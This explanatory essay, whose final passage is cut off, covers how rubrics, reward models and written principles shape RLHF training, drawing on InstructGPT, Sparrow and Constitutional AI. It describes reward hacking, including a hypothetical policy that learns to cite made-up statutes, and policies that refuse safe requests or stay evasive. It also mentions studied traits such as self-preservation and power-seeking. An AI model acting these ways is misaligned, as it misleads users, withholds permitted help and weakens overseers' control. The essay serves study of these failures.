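# Writing rubrics as reward specifications: how explicit criteria steer human-feedback training

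## What a rubric does in training a language model

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. The term comes from education, where teachers mark essays against rubrics. Developers of large language models now write rubrics too and train models on the resulting scores, so a sentence in a rubric can change how a chatbot writes. This practice is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that train a model to give answers that score well under some measure of human judgement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the origins of these methods to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

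Suppose a user asks a language model what to do about a landlord who won't return a deposit. One answer, four sentences long, tells the user to send a written demand, allow two weeks, and file in small-claims court if no money arrives. Another fills a page. It warns that the rules differ from place to place, asks where the user lives, lists evidence to collect, and supplies a template letter, but it doesn't explain what happens if the landlord ignores the letter. A tenant who wants to act this afternoon would probably prefer the short answer, while a housing lawyer might prefer the long one because it warns about local rules. Unless a rubric specifies whether brevity counts, and how much it counts against that warning, two people judging the same pair of answers can train the model toward opposite preferences.

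### From a pretrained model to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This stage, pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to help the person typing. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training sequence that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models and that most later work builds on. Labellers, people paid to write and judge answers, first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained model to imitate them. Labellers then compared answers that models had produced. The researchers used those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer.

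The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Its training minimises this loss, averaged over all the compared pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other answer, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, the model implies a 73% chance that a labeller would choose it, and the loss is 0.31. If the preferred answer scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores to reduce it. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs.

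Only differences enter the loss. Adding 100 to every score would change nothing, so a reward model's score has no meaning taken alone.

In the last stage the model practises. It answers questions, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The literature calls the model in training the policy, written $\pi$, and the basic objective is to maximise

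$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training questions $x$ and over answers $y$ that the policy produces. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term penalises the policy for drifting away from that copy. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about $2.3\beta$ of reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, which had learned from answers much like those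 of the starting model. There is little reason to trust its scores on very different text.

This last stage used to be a small part of training. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces SemiAnalysis estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing is divided. In these estimates, post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% of the total in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. A great deal of computing now goes into optimizing for whatever $r$ measures.

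### Where the number can come from

Nothing in the objective requires a reward model. Any procedure that turns a question and an answer into a number will do.

For some questions, a short program is enough to grade the answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains a model on mathematics problems and rewards only correctness, using code to test whether the model's result is equivalent to the known one. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also uses a rule-based check. Such checks leave little room for dispute, but they need an answer key, and the deposit question has none.

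A labeller can state an overall preference between any two answers, on any subject and for any mixture of reasons, without an answer key. But the reward model never receives those reasons. If it scores the long answer about deposits higher, that may be because the answer is careful or just long, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Rubrics take something from each. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, a course lecture on synthetic data, presents them as a way to extend the automatic check to tasks without a clearly verifiable answer, and dates their rise to late 2024 and 2025. The author of a rubric breaks "a good answer" into statements that are each easier to check than the whole. For the deposit question, a small invented rubric might look like this:

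| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to demand the deposit in writing | 3 | met | met |
| Points out that the rules depend on where the user lives | 2 | not met | met |
| Explains what to do if the landlord ignores the demand | 2 | met | not met |
| Stays under 150 words | 1 | met | not met |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 5 |

Each row is a criterion, and its weight is the number of points it carries. A grader, which is a language model with instructions to apply the rubric, reads the question and an answer and returns a verdict on each criterion, usually "met" or "not met". Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum:

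$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ criteria, $w_k$ is its weight, and $s$ is the grader's score for it, here 1 or 0. The short answer wins by 6 to 5. Raise the weight on local rules from 2 to 4 and the long answer wins by 7 to 6. No fact about deposits has changed, only the author's view of what matters.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, say a rubric needs explicit wording, an organised structure, independent criteria, and criteria that different evaluators can check with the same result. They call yes-or-no criteria like those above atomic. An analytic rubric instead gives a graded score on each of several dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy. They call a single overall mark holistic and regard it as a forerunner of rubrics in this sense. Independence is the hardest of the four requirements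 to meet. Even in the deposit rubric, the word limit competes with the other three rows, since every explanation uses up words.

Splitting a judgement into criteria still leaves some judgement to the grader. Lambert gives an abbreviated rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. A grader can check whether the answer "includes exactly five distinct artifacts" by counting, but whether it "uses engaging language that stimulates curiosity" depends on the grader's taste.

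Both of these are prompt-specific rubrics, written for one question. A general rubric applies the same criteria to every question, as does a constitution, which is a set of broad written principles for a model's behaviour. Shan and Shao treat a constitution and a prompt-specific rubric as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is written before its author has seen the question and a prompt-specific rubric is written after.

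### What training does with the total

A total of 6 is neither good nor bad until there is something to compare it with. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an additional model to estimate how much reward to expect. That model is typically about as large as the policy, so it is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which much work on rubrics has since adopted. The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in that paper. Each answer gets its reward, and the average of the group serves as the standard of comparison. An answer's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

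$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

$G$ is the number of answers in the group and $r_i$ is the reward for the $i$-th answer. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits the incentive to change the model much in any one update.

The policy learns from a criterion only when some answers in the group meet it and others do not. For example, if four answers to the deposit question have totals of 6, 5, 5 and 4, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four answers told the user to write to the landlord, that criterion, which has the largest weight in the rubric, added 3 points to every total. Subtracting the mean cancels those points, so the advantages would be the same without the criterion.

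Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a criterion's weight when the answers in a group differ only on that criterion, so a weight of 1 produces the same advantages as a weight of 3. Weights affect the advantages only when the answers differ on more than one criterion, where they set how much each criterion counts relative to the others.

The same arithmetic can leave a group with no training signal when answers are checked automatically, because the rewards are all equal if every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. A rubric with several criteria will produce ties less often, which is a practical advantage for open-ended questions.

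The grader's verdicts show exactly where an answer fell short, but the basic form of GRPO loses this detail because it gives every token of an answer the same advantage. If the short answer about deposits loses points for ignoring local rules, the lower score also reduces the advantage of the tokens that give good advice on small-claims court. Over many groups, training should still favor mentioning local rules, since answers that do so will tend to score higher, other things being equal. The policy is ordinarily given only the question, so the rubric's wording affects it only through the grader's verdicts.

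Papers differ on whether to use a drift penalty. *DeepSeekMath* keeps it as a separate term with $\beta = 0.04$, while *Reasoning Curriculum* drops it to encourage exploration and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* also omits it. The two papers that leave it out reward mathematical answers that a program can check. When a language model judges open-ended answers instead, an answer can more easily score well for reasons other than quality, so the case for keeping some penalty is probably stronger.

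### Three places for written criteria

A rubric can enter this process early or late. The oldest method is to include it in the instructions that developers give to labellers, as with InstructGPT. Labellers choose between answers using the criteria and their own judgement. The reward model learns from these choices, and the policy learns from the reward model. Because the rubric affects the reward model's scores only through the labellers' choices, a developer who changes a criterion has to collect new comparisons and train a new reward model for the change to take effect.

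A developer can also give the instructions to a grader instead of the labeller. In the version Lambert describes, the grader receives a question, some written principles and two answers marked A and B, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. The developer can then train a reward model on the grader's choices, as before. This is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from early debates about the method, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while a model's labels are consistent but have biases that training can build into the policy. Lambert says frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

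The most direct route uses no comparisons. The grader scores each answer against the criteria, and the weighted total is the reward, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues. The developer can edit a criterion and train on the new version the same day. This route overlaps with the previous one, because a developer can also use rubric totals to sort answers into better and worse and then train on the pairs. Shan and Shao count both as rubric-guided methods.

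### A readable reward is still a stand-in

Suppose the author of the deposit rubric adds the criterion "Names the law that governs deposits where the user lives." The grader cannot look up the law, so it returns "met" whenever an answer contains a plausible-looking title. Some answers in each group will admit that they do not know the law, and some will make one up. The made-up laws score higher, GRPO reinforces those answers, and after enough updates the policy confidently cites imaginary statutes. The average reward has risen even though the advice has become worse. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises while what it was meant to measure fails to improve or gets worse. It does not require any intention to cheat, because the update reinforces whatever scored above the group's average. Researchers have measured reward hacking in real training runs.

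A person can read this rubric, notice the weak line and rewrite it, perhaps by giving the grader the text of the relevant law. This is a real advantage over a reward model, whose parameters nobody can read and revise in this way. But the author wanted tenants to get their deposits back, and training uses only the grader's verdicts on text. A better-worded criterion improves those verdicts without adding any information about what happens to tenants. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of a rubric as overfitting to a point estimate. A sensible author could have written many different lists for the deposit question, each missing something different, and the policy is trained against the one the author happened to write.

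## Instructions for human labellers

In the early 2020s, developers who trained language models on human feedback wrote their criteria into instruction sheets for paid labellers. Today they would give much of that text to an automated grader instead. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published enough about these early projects for readers to trace a criterion from the instruction sheet to the trained model and see where its meaning changed.

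### What OpenAI asked its labellers to do

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labellers for InstructGPT. Candidates took a screening test in which they ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own. They used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff for hiring.

The researchers kept changing the instructions after that, rewriting passages that were confusing or inconsistent and revising others as they worked out what they wanted to measure. At one stage they asked labellers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. A labeller can settle those by reading the answer, though an answer that has none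 of these problems can still do harm.

The researchers also gave labellers two orders of priority. While producing the data used to train the reward model, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this order for the final evaluations of the policy, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they "really care about".

Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. The reverse would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it would start refusing innocuous ones too. Different applications also tolerate different risks. With this ordering, InstructGPT usually did what the user asked even when that could cause harm. When explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced much more toxic text than GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built from. The ordering was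 not the only cause, since a model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following bad ones. But training on the judgements of labellers who put helpfulness first did little to make the reward model score refusals highly.

OpenAI's published evaluation sheet ranks these priorities in detail. Labellers were usually to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could make an exception if another answer was much more helpful, was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and did not concern a high-stakes subject such as therapy, loan applications, or medical or legal advice. The question about the landlord's deposit would count as legal advice, so the exception would not apply, and an answer that made up a statute should normally lose to one that admitted not knowing the law. In borderline cases, labellers were to imagine which answer they would rather get from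 a customer assistant. They still had to judge for themselves what counted as "much more helpful".

The researchers also gave guidance outside the written instructions, by training new labellers and answering questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They adopted this close work with labellers from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, by Stiennon and colleagues. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes that project's definition of its task, which was to produce summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". With that goal, the purpose of feedback is to bring labellers' choices closer to the researchers'. Some of the working criteria were therefore in chat messages, and someone who later read only the instructions would not find them.

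### How often labellers agreed

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarisation project, the researchers themselves agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the labellers did much better than chance but still disagreed on roughly one comparison in four.

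A reward model trained on labellers' choices can't be expected to predict them much better than another labeller would. Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, which is about as well as one labeller predicts another.

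Most comparisons had only one labeller, to save money. The data therefore rarely shows whether a choice was obvious or whether another labeller would have reversed it, and the training loss treats both kinds of choice the same.

### From a choice to a score

A model can learn a different criterion from the one its labellers were given. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward epistemic humility, which means admitting uncertainty, and the trained model sometimes hedged unnecessarily. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball, although the pumpkin would very likely be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers tended to favour answers that hedged and that the reward model learned this preference. They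 didn't test the explanation, but a reward model is trained without the labellers' reasons, so it can learn to score cautious phrases highly on any question, including easy ones.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that labellers report the guideline they relied on along with each label. It points out that the usual annotation methods don't record this, so the link between guideline and label is lost. With such a record, a developer could find every comparison that a labeller decided on grounds of humility and check whether the preferred answers were uncertain about the right things.

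Detailed instructions don't prevent failures caused by the mix of examples. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, gave safety-related requests to labellers who knew the company's policies and had done similar work for months. The labellers rated four answers to each request from 1 to 7, following detailed scoring guidelines. The first policy trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced the problem to the comparisons for safe requests, which contained too few low-rated refusals for the reward model to learn that needless refusals are bad.

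### What happens when the instructions leave a gap

In another OpenAI experiment, labellers ranked answers to users who had written about self-harm. Some favoured answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. Mu and colleagues use the case to show that when instructions are underspecified, labellers have to fall back on their own biases.

A conscientious labeller could easily make this mistake. If the labeller pictures an American user, an answer with a phone number looks better than one that only expresses sympathy, because the number is concrete help. Comparisons like these train the reward model to favour answers with the number, and the policy may then give it to somebody in Nairobi. An agreement rate would not expose the problem, because labellers who share an assumption will agree with one another.

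A general instruction might not have been enough either. InstructGPT's evaluation sheet included an instruction to be sensitive to international differences. For example, "football" shouldn't mean American football, and "the president" isn't necessarily the US president. A labeller could follow that advice for months without connecting it to phone numbers. Once somebody noticed the gap, the developer could fix future labels by adding a sentence about checking the user's country, but would often still have to relabel the old data or collect more.

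### Sparrow and its 23 rules

DeepMind tried to leave fewer gaps in its instructions to labellers for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web and show evidence for its claims. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke good behaviour into 23 short rules, each of which had to make sense on its own, and asked labellers about them separately. The rules include "Do not offer financial advice" and "Do not make statements which are threatening". Others require honesty about being a machine, such as not claiming to have a body, and a few cover ordinary conversation, such as staying on topic. The researchers drew most of the harm rules from published work on harmful language, consulted an in-house legal expert on the rules about professional advice, and based most of the conversational rules on mistakes an earlier version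 had made.

Sparrow's labellers had two main tasks. In one, they read an unfinished conversation and chose the best of several possible replies, as InstructGPT's labellers had done. In the other, called adversarial probing, a labeller saw one rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it in conversation. The same labeller then rated whether Sparrow had broken the rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely" breaking it to "definitely" following it. The researchers reduced these ratings to "break" or "follow" and discarded the unsure ones. They collected 14,576 probing conversations.

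Sparrow's developers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of data. The preference model scores a reply by how likely labellers are to choose it. The rule model receives a conversation, the text of one rule, and a yes-or-no question about whether Sparrow followed that rule, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes". InstructGPT's reward model, by contrast, never received the wording of a criterion.

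During reinforcement learning, the reward for one of Sparrow's replies combined the two:

$$R = \tilde{R}_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i} - P$$

Here $\tilde{R}_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference score, $\tilde{R}_{\text{rule}_i}$ is the score for following rule $i$, $n$ is the number of rules, and $P$ is a penalty for length and faulty formatting. The tildes mark scores that the researchers rescaled because the two models' outputs covered different ranges. The average gives every rule the same nominal weight, so the rule against threats counts no more in the formula than the rule against needless repetition.

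Both parts of the reward mattered. When the researchers trained on preferences alone, labellers liked the replies much more, but the policy also broke rules more often. Adding the rule scores reduced violations, and labellers still preferred the result to the model before training. The final system also generated eight candidate replies each time and picked the one with the highest combined score from the two reward models.

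When labellers tried to make this system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, so ordinary users would probably see fewer violations. But the figure counts only violations of the one rule each labeller had been given. It covers 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the four about good conversation and one general rule against harm.

The rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice showed no improvement. Glaese and colleagues suggest three causes. Sparrow could often find a web page to support a bad reply. To protect labellers' well-being, the researchers had collected less data on some rules. And many of the people choosing between replies had never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without knowing it. The shortage of data is a weak explanation for the medical rule. Labellers gave 1,168 ratings on it, compared with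 734 on conspiracy theories and 284 on sexual aggression, neither of which is among the five rules that failed to improve. The untrained preference labellers seem a more likely cause there, since people who hadn't been told about the rule would tend to choose a confident medical answer.

The rule on stereotypes also shows a limit of judging one conversation at a time. On questions where the correct answer was "I don't know", a measure of stereotyped answers rose from 0.05 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 after it, on a scale where 0 means no lean either way. Much of the increase seems to come from the policy answering "I don't know" less often and guessing along stereotyped lines instead. A labeller may not recognise a single wrong guess about who in a story forgot something as a stereotype, because the pattern only appears across many answers.

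### Is a specific rule better than a general one?

Glaese and colleagues tested whether splitting harm into specific rules was worthwhile. They collected 1,078 conversations with an untuned version of the chatbot. Labellers tried to make it break one specific rule in 538 of them and a general rule against making harmful statements in the other 540, where the instructions listed the specific rules as examples of harm. Other labellers then re-rated the conversations. Each conversation received two independent ratings on each rule, and several people shared this work because nobody rated more than five rules per conversation.

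Labellers aiming at a specific rule were more likely to produce a violation of it than labellers aiming at harm in general. The effect was especially clear for financial advice, which labellers with the general rule seldom thought of, even though it was on the list in front of them. This matters because a rule model needs examples of violations to learn from.

Specific rules also led to better agreement between labellers. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 when they combined the answers on specific rules into one verdict on whether the chatbot had broken any of them, and 0.37 when they asked directly about the general rule for the same conversations. Both values are low for a careful labelling project, but the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

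The last comparison was between two classifiers, both trained to detect whether a conversation broke any rule. One read the text of each rule, and the other gave a single safety score. The researchers compared them by the probability of scoring a random violation as worse than a random clean conversation:

| Training data | Classifier that reads the rules | Single safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 0.85 | 0.77 |
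| Half of it | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The classifier that read the rules, trained on half the data, beat the other classifier trained on all of it. The full set had only about 377 conversations, and the two classifiers produced their scores in different ways, so the rule text may not explain the whole difference.

The general rule did have a use, because at least 19 of the conversations that targeted it (about 3%) contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered, such as an unlisted kind of misinformation. This is a decent reason to keep one broad question on the sheet as a way to find the next specific rule. But Glaese and colleagues think that nobody can keep more than a handful of rules in mind at once, so each new rule means paying for more separate judgements.

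### Fixing the answer or asking for an opinion

Sparrow's rule raters had to apply somebody else's standard, but a developer could instead ask labellers for their own opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first kind of instruction prescriptive and the second descriptive. Prescriptive instructions are for training a model to apply one view consistently, as a social media company needs when it enforces a content policy. Descriptive instructions are for finding out what different people think. Röttger and colleagues consider both legitimate but object to projects that don't choose between them, because the resulting labels neither apply one standard nor give a usable picture of the disagreement.

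They showed the difference with an experiment on hate speech. Sixty labellers, in three random groups of 20, judged the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

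Fleiss' kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. The 73.9% agreement in the first row is weaker evidence of consistent labelling than the similar figure for InstructGPT's labellers. A kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement on these posts, presumably because one label was much more common than the other. If chance agreement on InstructGPT's comparisons was 50%, the same correction gives about 0.45.

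The third group is the most useful for anyone writing a rubric. These labellers had a definition and a question that asked them to apply a standard, but they agreed no better than people giving their personal feelings. Agreement rose only with the detailed guidelines. But 20 people applying a mistaken guideline would also agree with one another, so the experiment shows that guidelines can lead labellers to apply the same view, whether or not that view is good. Röttger and colleagues see an advantage in writing the view down, since outsiders can then read it and object.

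Detailed guidelines usually include examples, which can bias labellers. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had followed instructions to write questions or similar items. On average, about 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a simple word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items that workers wrote. In Quoref, a reading-comprehension dataset, 36% of the example questions asked for a name in the same few words, as did about 59% of the workers' questions. For two datasets, the researchers also looked at what workers wrote without examples, and the patterns were much rarer. Because these workers were writing, the result applies most directly to the sample answers that labellers write for fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether examples affect rankings in the same way, but instructions in which every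 good answer is long might lead labellers to favour length in both writing and ranking.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic chose to give crowdworkers very little instruction and largely let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers selected workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the model and did not screen them for agreement. They later found that they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

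Bai and colleagues were firmer about honesty. They told workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest, which presumably explains why the models became somewhat more honest. But they didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking. The reward model had a similar weakness. In one test, on a question about US presidential elections, it scored a fluent explanation with wrong numbers much higher than a reply that admitted to not knowing. Bai and colleagues note that researchers had written both replies, so they may have differed from anything in the training data. Still, labellers who don't check facts can only reward an answer for seeming honest, and the reward model learns only from their choices.

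### Whose judgement is it?

Whether labellers should follow the instructions or their own opinion depends on why the designers want the label. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, labellers stand in for the designers and judge new cases as the designers would, so the designers can overrule them freely. In the evidence role, labellers know something the designers don't, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the authority role, labellers have a right to decide because they represent the public, and the designers should accept the decision even if they disagree.

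The roles lead to different instructions, and also to different ways of hiring people and checking their work:

| Role of the labeller | Who should label | How to treat disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | As error, to correct against the designers' answers | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong | Is this medication dose correct? |
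| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | As part of the finding, to keep as a percentage | Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? |
| Authority | A random, representative group | As something for a fair procedure, such as a vote, to settle | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election? |

Detailed prescriptive instructions are suitable when labellers are meant to apply the author's judgment to more examples. They would defeat the purpose of a survey of what a community finds offensive, because labellers would report the author's view instead of their own. Screening labellers for agreement with the researchers has the same effect, so a company that wants to know what the public thinks shouldn't reject applicants who disagree.

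Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, which is hard to dispute, since Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. But Coyne complains that the instruction sheet didn't make this clear to labellers. They had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and could have thought this meant applying company policy, their own opinion or society's. Coyne conjectures that such ambiguity may partly explain low agreement between labellers, though this somewhat understates the help they had from a page of definitions and a chat room. The researchers in the summarisation project knew whose judgement they wanted and still agreed only 73% of the time, so clearing up the ambiguity would probably not remove most of the disagreement.

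Sparrow is harder to classify. Coyne counts it as evidence because whether a reply breaks a rule sounds like an objective matter. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, trained labellers on tasks the researchers had already answered, and used data only from labellers who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks in the tasks that had them. By Coyne's own criteria, those are signs of extension. The other half of Sparrow's data, where labellers picked the reply they thought best, left more room for their own views. A single system can contain both kinds of label, and adding them into one reward hides the difference.

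Coyne advises separating the dimensions of a judgement and collecting labels for each in the way that suits it. A developer could decide on tone in-house, ask pharmacists about doses and poll a representative sample about offensiveness. This fits well with rubrics, which already divide a judgement into criteria. The approach costs more than a single labelling project, and it leaves open how much each part should count in the final reward. Coyne acknowledges this and answers that the weighting is itself a judgement that designers, experts or the public might make.

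### From labellers to graders

By 2024 some instructions for labellers were almost as explicit as scoring code. Mu and colleagues give a simplified example for requests that the model should refuse. An answer scores 7 if it briefly apologises and says the model can't help, loses a point for each fault, such as judgemental language, and scores 1 if it contains forbidden content. They observe that instructions this explicit are also ideal as a prompt for a language model. In their method, rule-based rewards, a grader applies the rules, and they labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts.

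Coyne (2026) still calls training on human feedback the dominant method and describes AI feedback as a major new trend. Where an AI grader replaces human labellers, people spend more time writing criteria and checking verdicts, and less time choosing between answers. It remains unclear whose judgement the label reflects. A designer who writes a principle against harmful answers applies their own view to new cases, but the grader's interpretation of "harmful" comes largely from its pretraining text.

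## Fixed rules and principles applied by a grader

Anthropic's early chatbot often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. It had learned this from crowdworkers, who rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) replaced the human labels for harm with labels from a language model applying 16 written principles, but kept human labels for helpfulness.

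"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also aimed to make the goals of training readable. Training on human feedback usually relies on tens of thousands of labels, and even when a developer publishes them, nobody can work out their combined effect. Anyone can read the paper's 16 principles in a few minutes, though they would still need to find out how the grader applies them.

### How a principle becomes a reward

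Constitutional AI begins by having a model rewrite its own answers. The researchers gave a model trained only to be helpful a set of requests meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked it to criticise its answer under one of the principles and rewrite it, and it added a warning that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. They did this four times per request, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

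The reward comes from a second stage. The fine-tuned model generated two answers to each of 182,831 provocative requests. The researchers then gave a grader the conversation, one randomly chosen principle, and the two answers, marked A and B. Under one principle, the better answer was the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers rescaled the grader's probabilities for A and B to add up to 1.

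The grader judged each comparison by one of 16 principles, drawn at random, so it used each principle for roughly 11,400 comparisons and never checked an answer against the whole list. This is quite different from adding up points for the deposit question. The principles are combined only when a reward model learns from all the comparisons. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles made the reward model noticeably more robust than using the same principle throughout.

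The grader's probability $p$ for answer A enters the reward model's loss directly:

$$\text{loss} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B. If $p$ is 1, this is the loss that OpenAI used for the choices of InstructGPT's labellers. For a single comparison, the loss is lowest when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is a gap of 0.41 if the grader gives A a 60% chance and 4.6 if it gives A a 99% chance. Close calls therefore push the scores less far apart than obvious ones do, whereas a labeller's choice alone doesn't show how close the call was.

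The researchers also tried letting the grader reason in writing before it chose. The reasoning usually stated which answer was better, so the grader's probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the log-odds between -0.41 and 0.41. Without this limit, the trained policy gave more extreme answers.

Bai and colleagues completed the reward model by adding 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, then trained the policy against it. Crowdworkers judged the resulting policy less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured the new policy because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the human labels had been collected earlier, without that instruction. Some of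 the improvement may therefore come from a better definition of harmlessness, which the researchers could also have given to human labellers, though human labels would have cost more.

With too much training, the policy became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or started adding stock phrases telling them they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

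### One general principle or many specific ones

The number of principles used in the rewriting stage had no significant effect on how harmless the answers were. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn good behaviour from roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity.

"Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI" compares a general constitution with principles aimed at five traits a chatbot might express: a desire for power, for self-preservation or for copying itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. Each trait has four principles. The general constitution has nine, all variations on the idea of doing what is best for humanity. One is to choose the answer that someone who "deeply loves humanity" would prefer.

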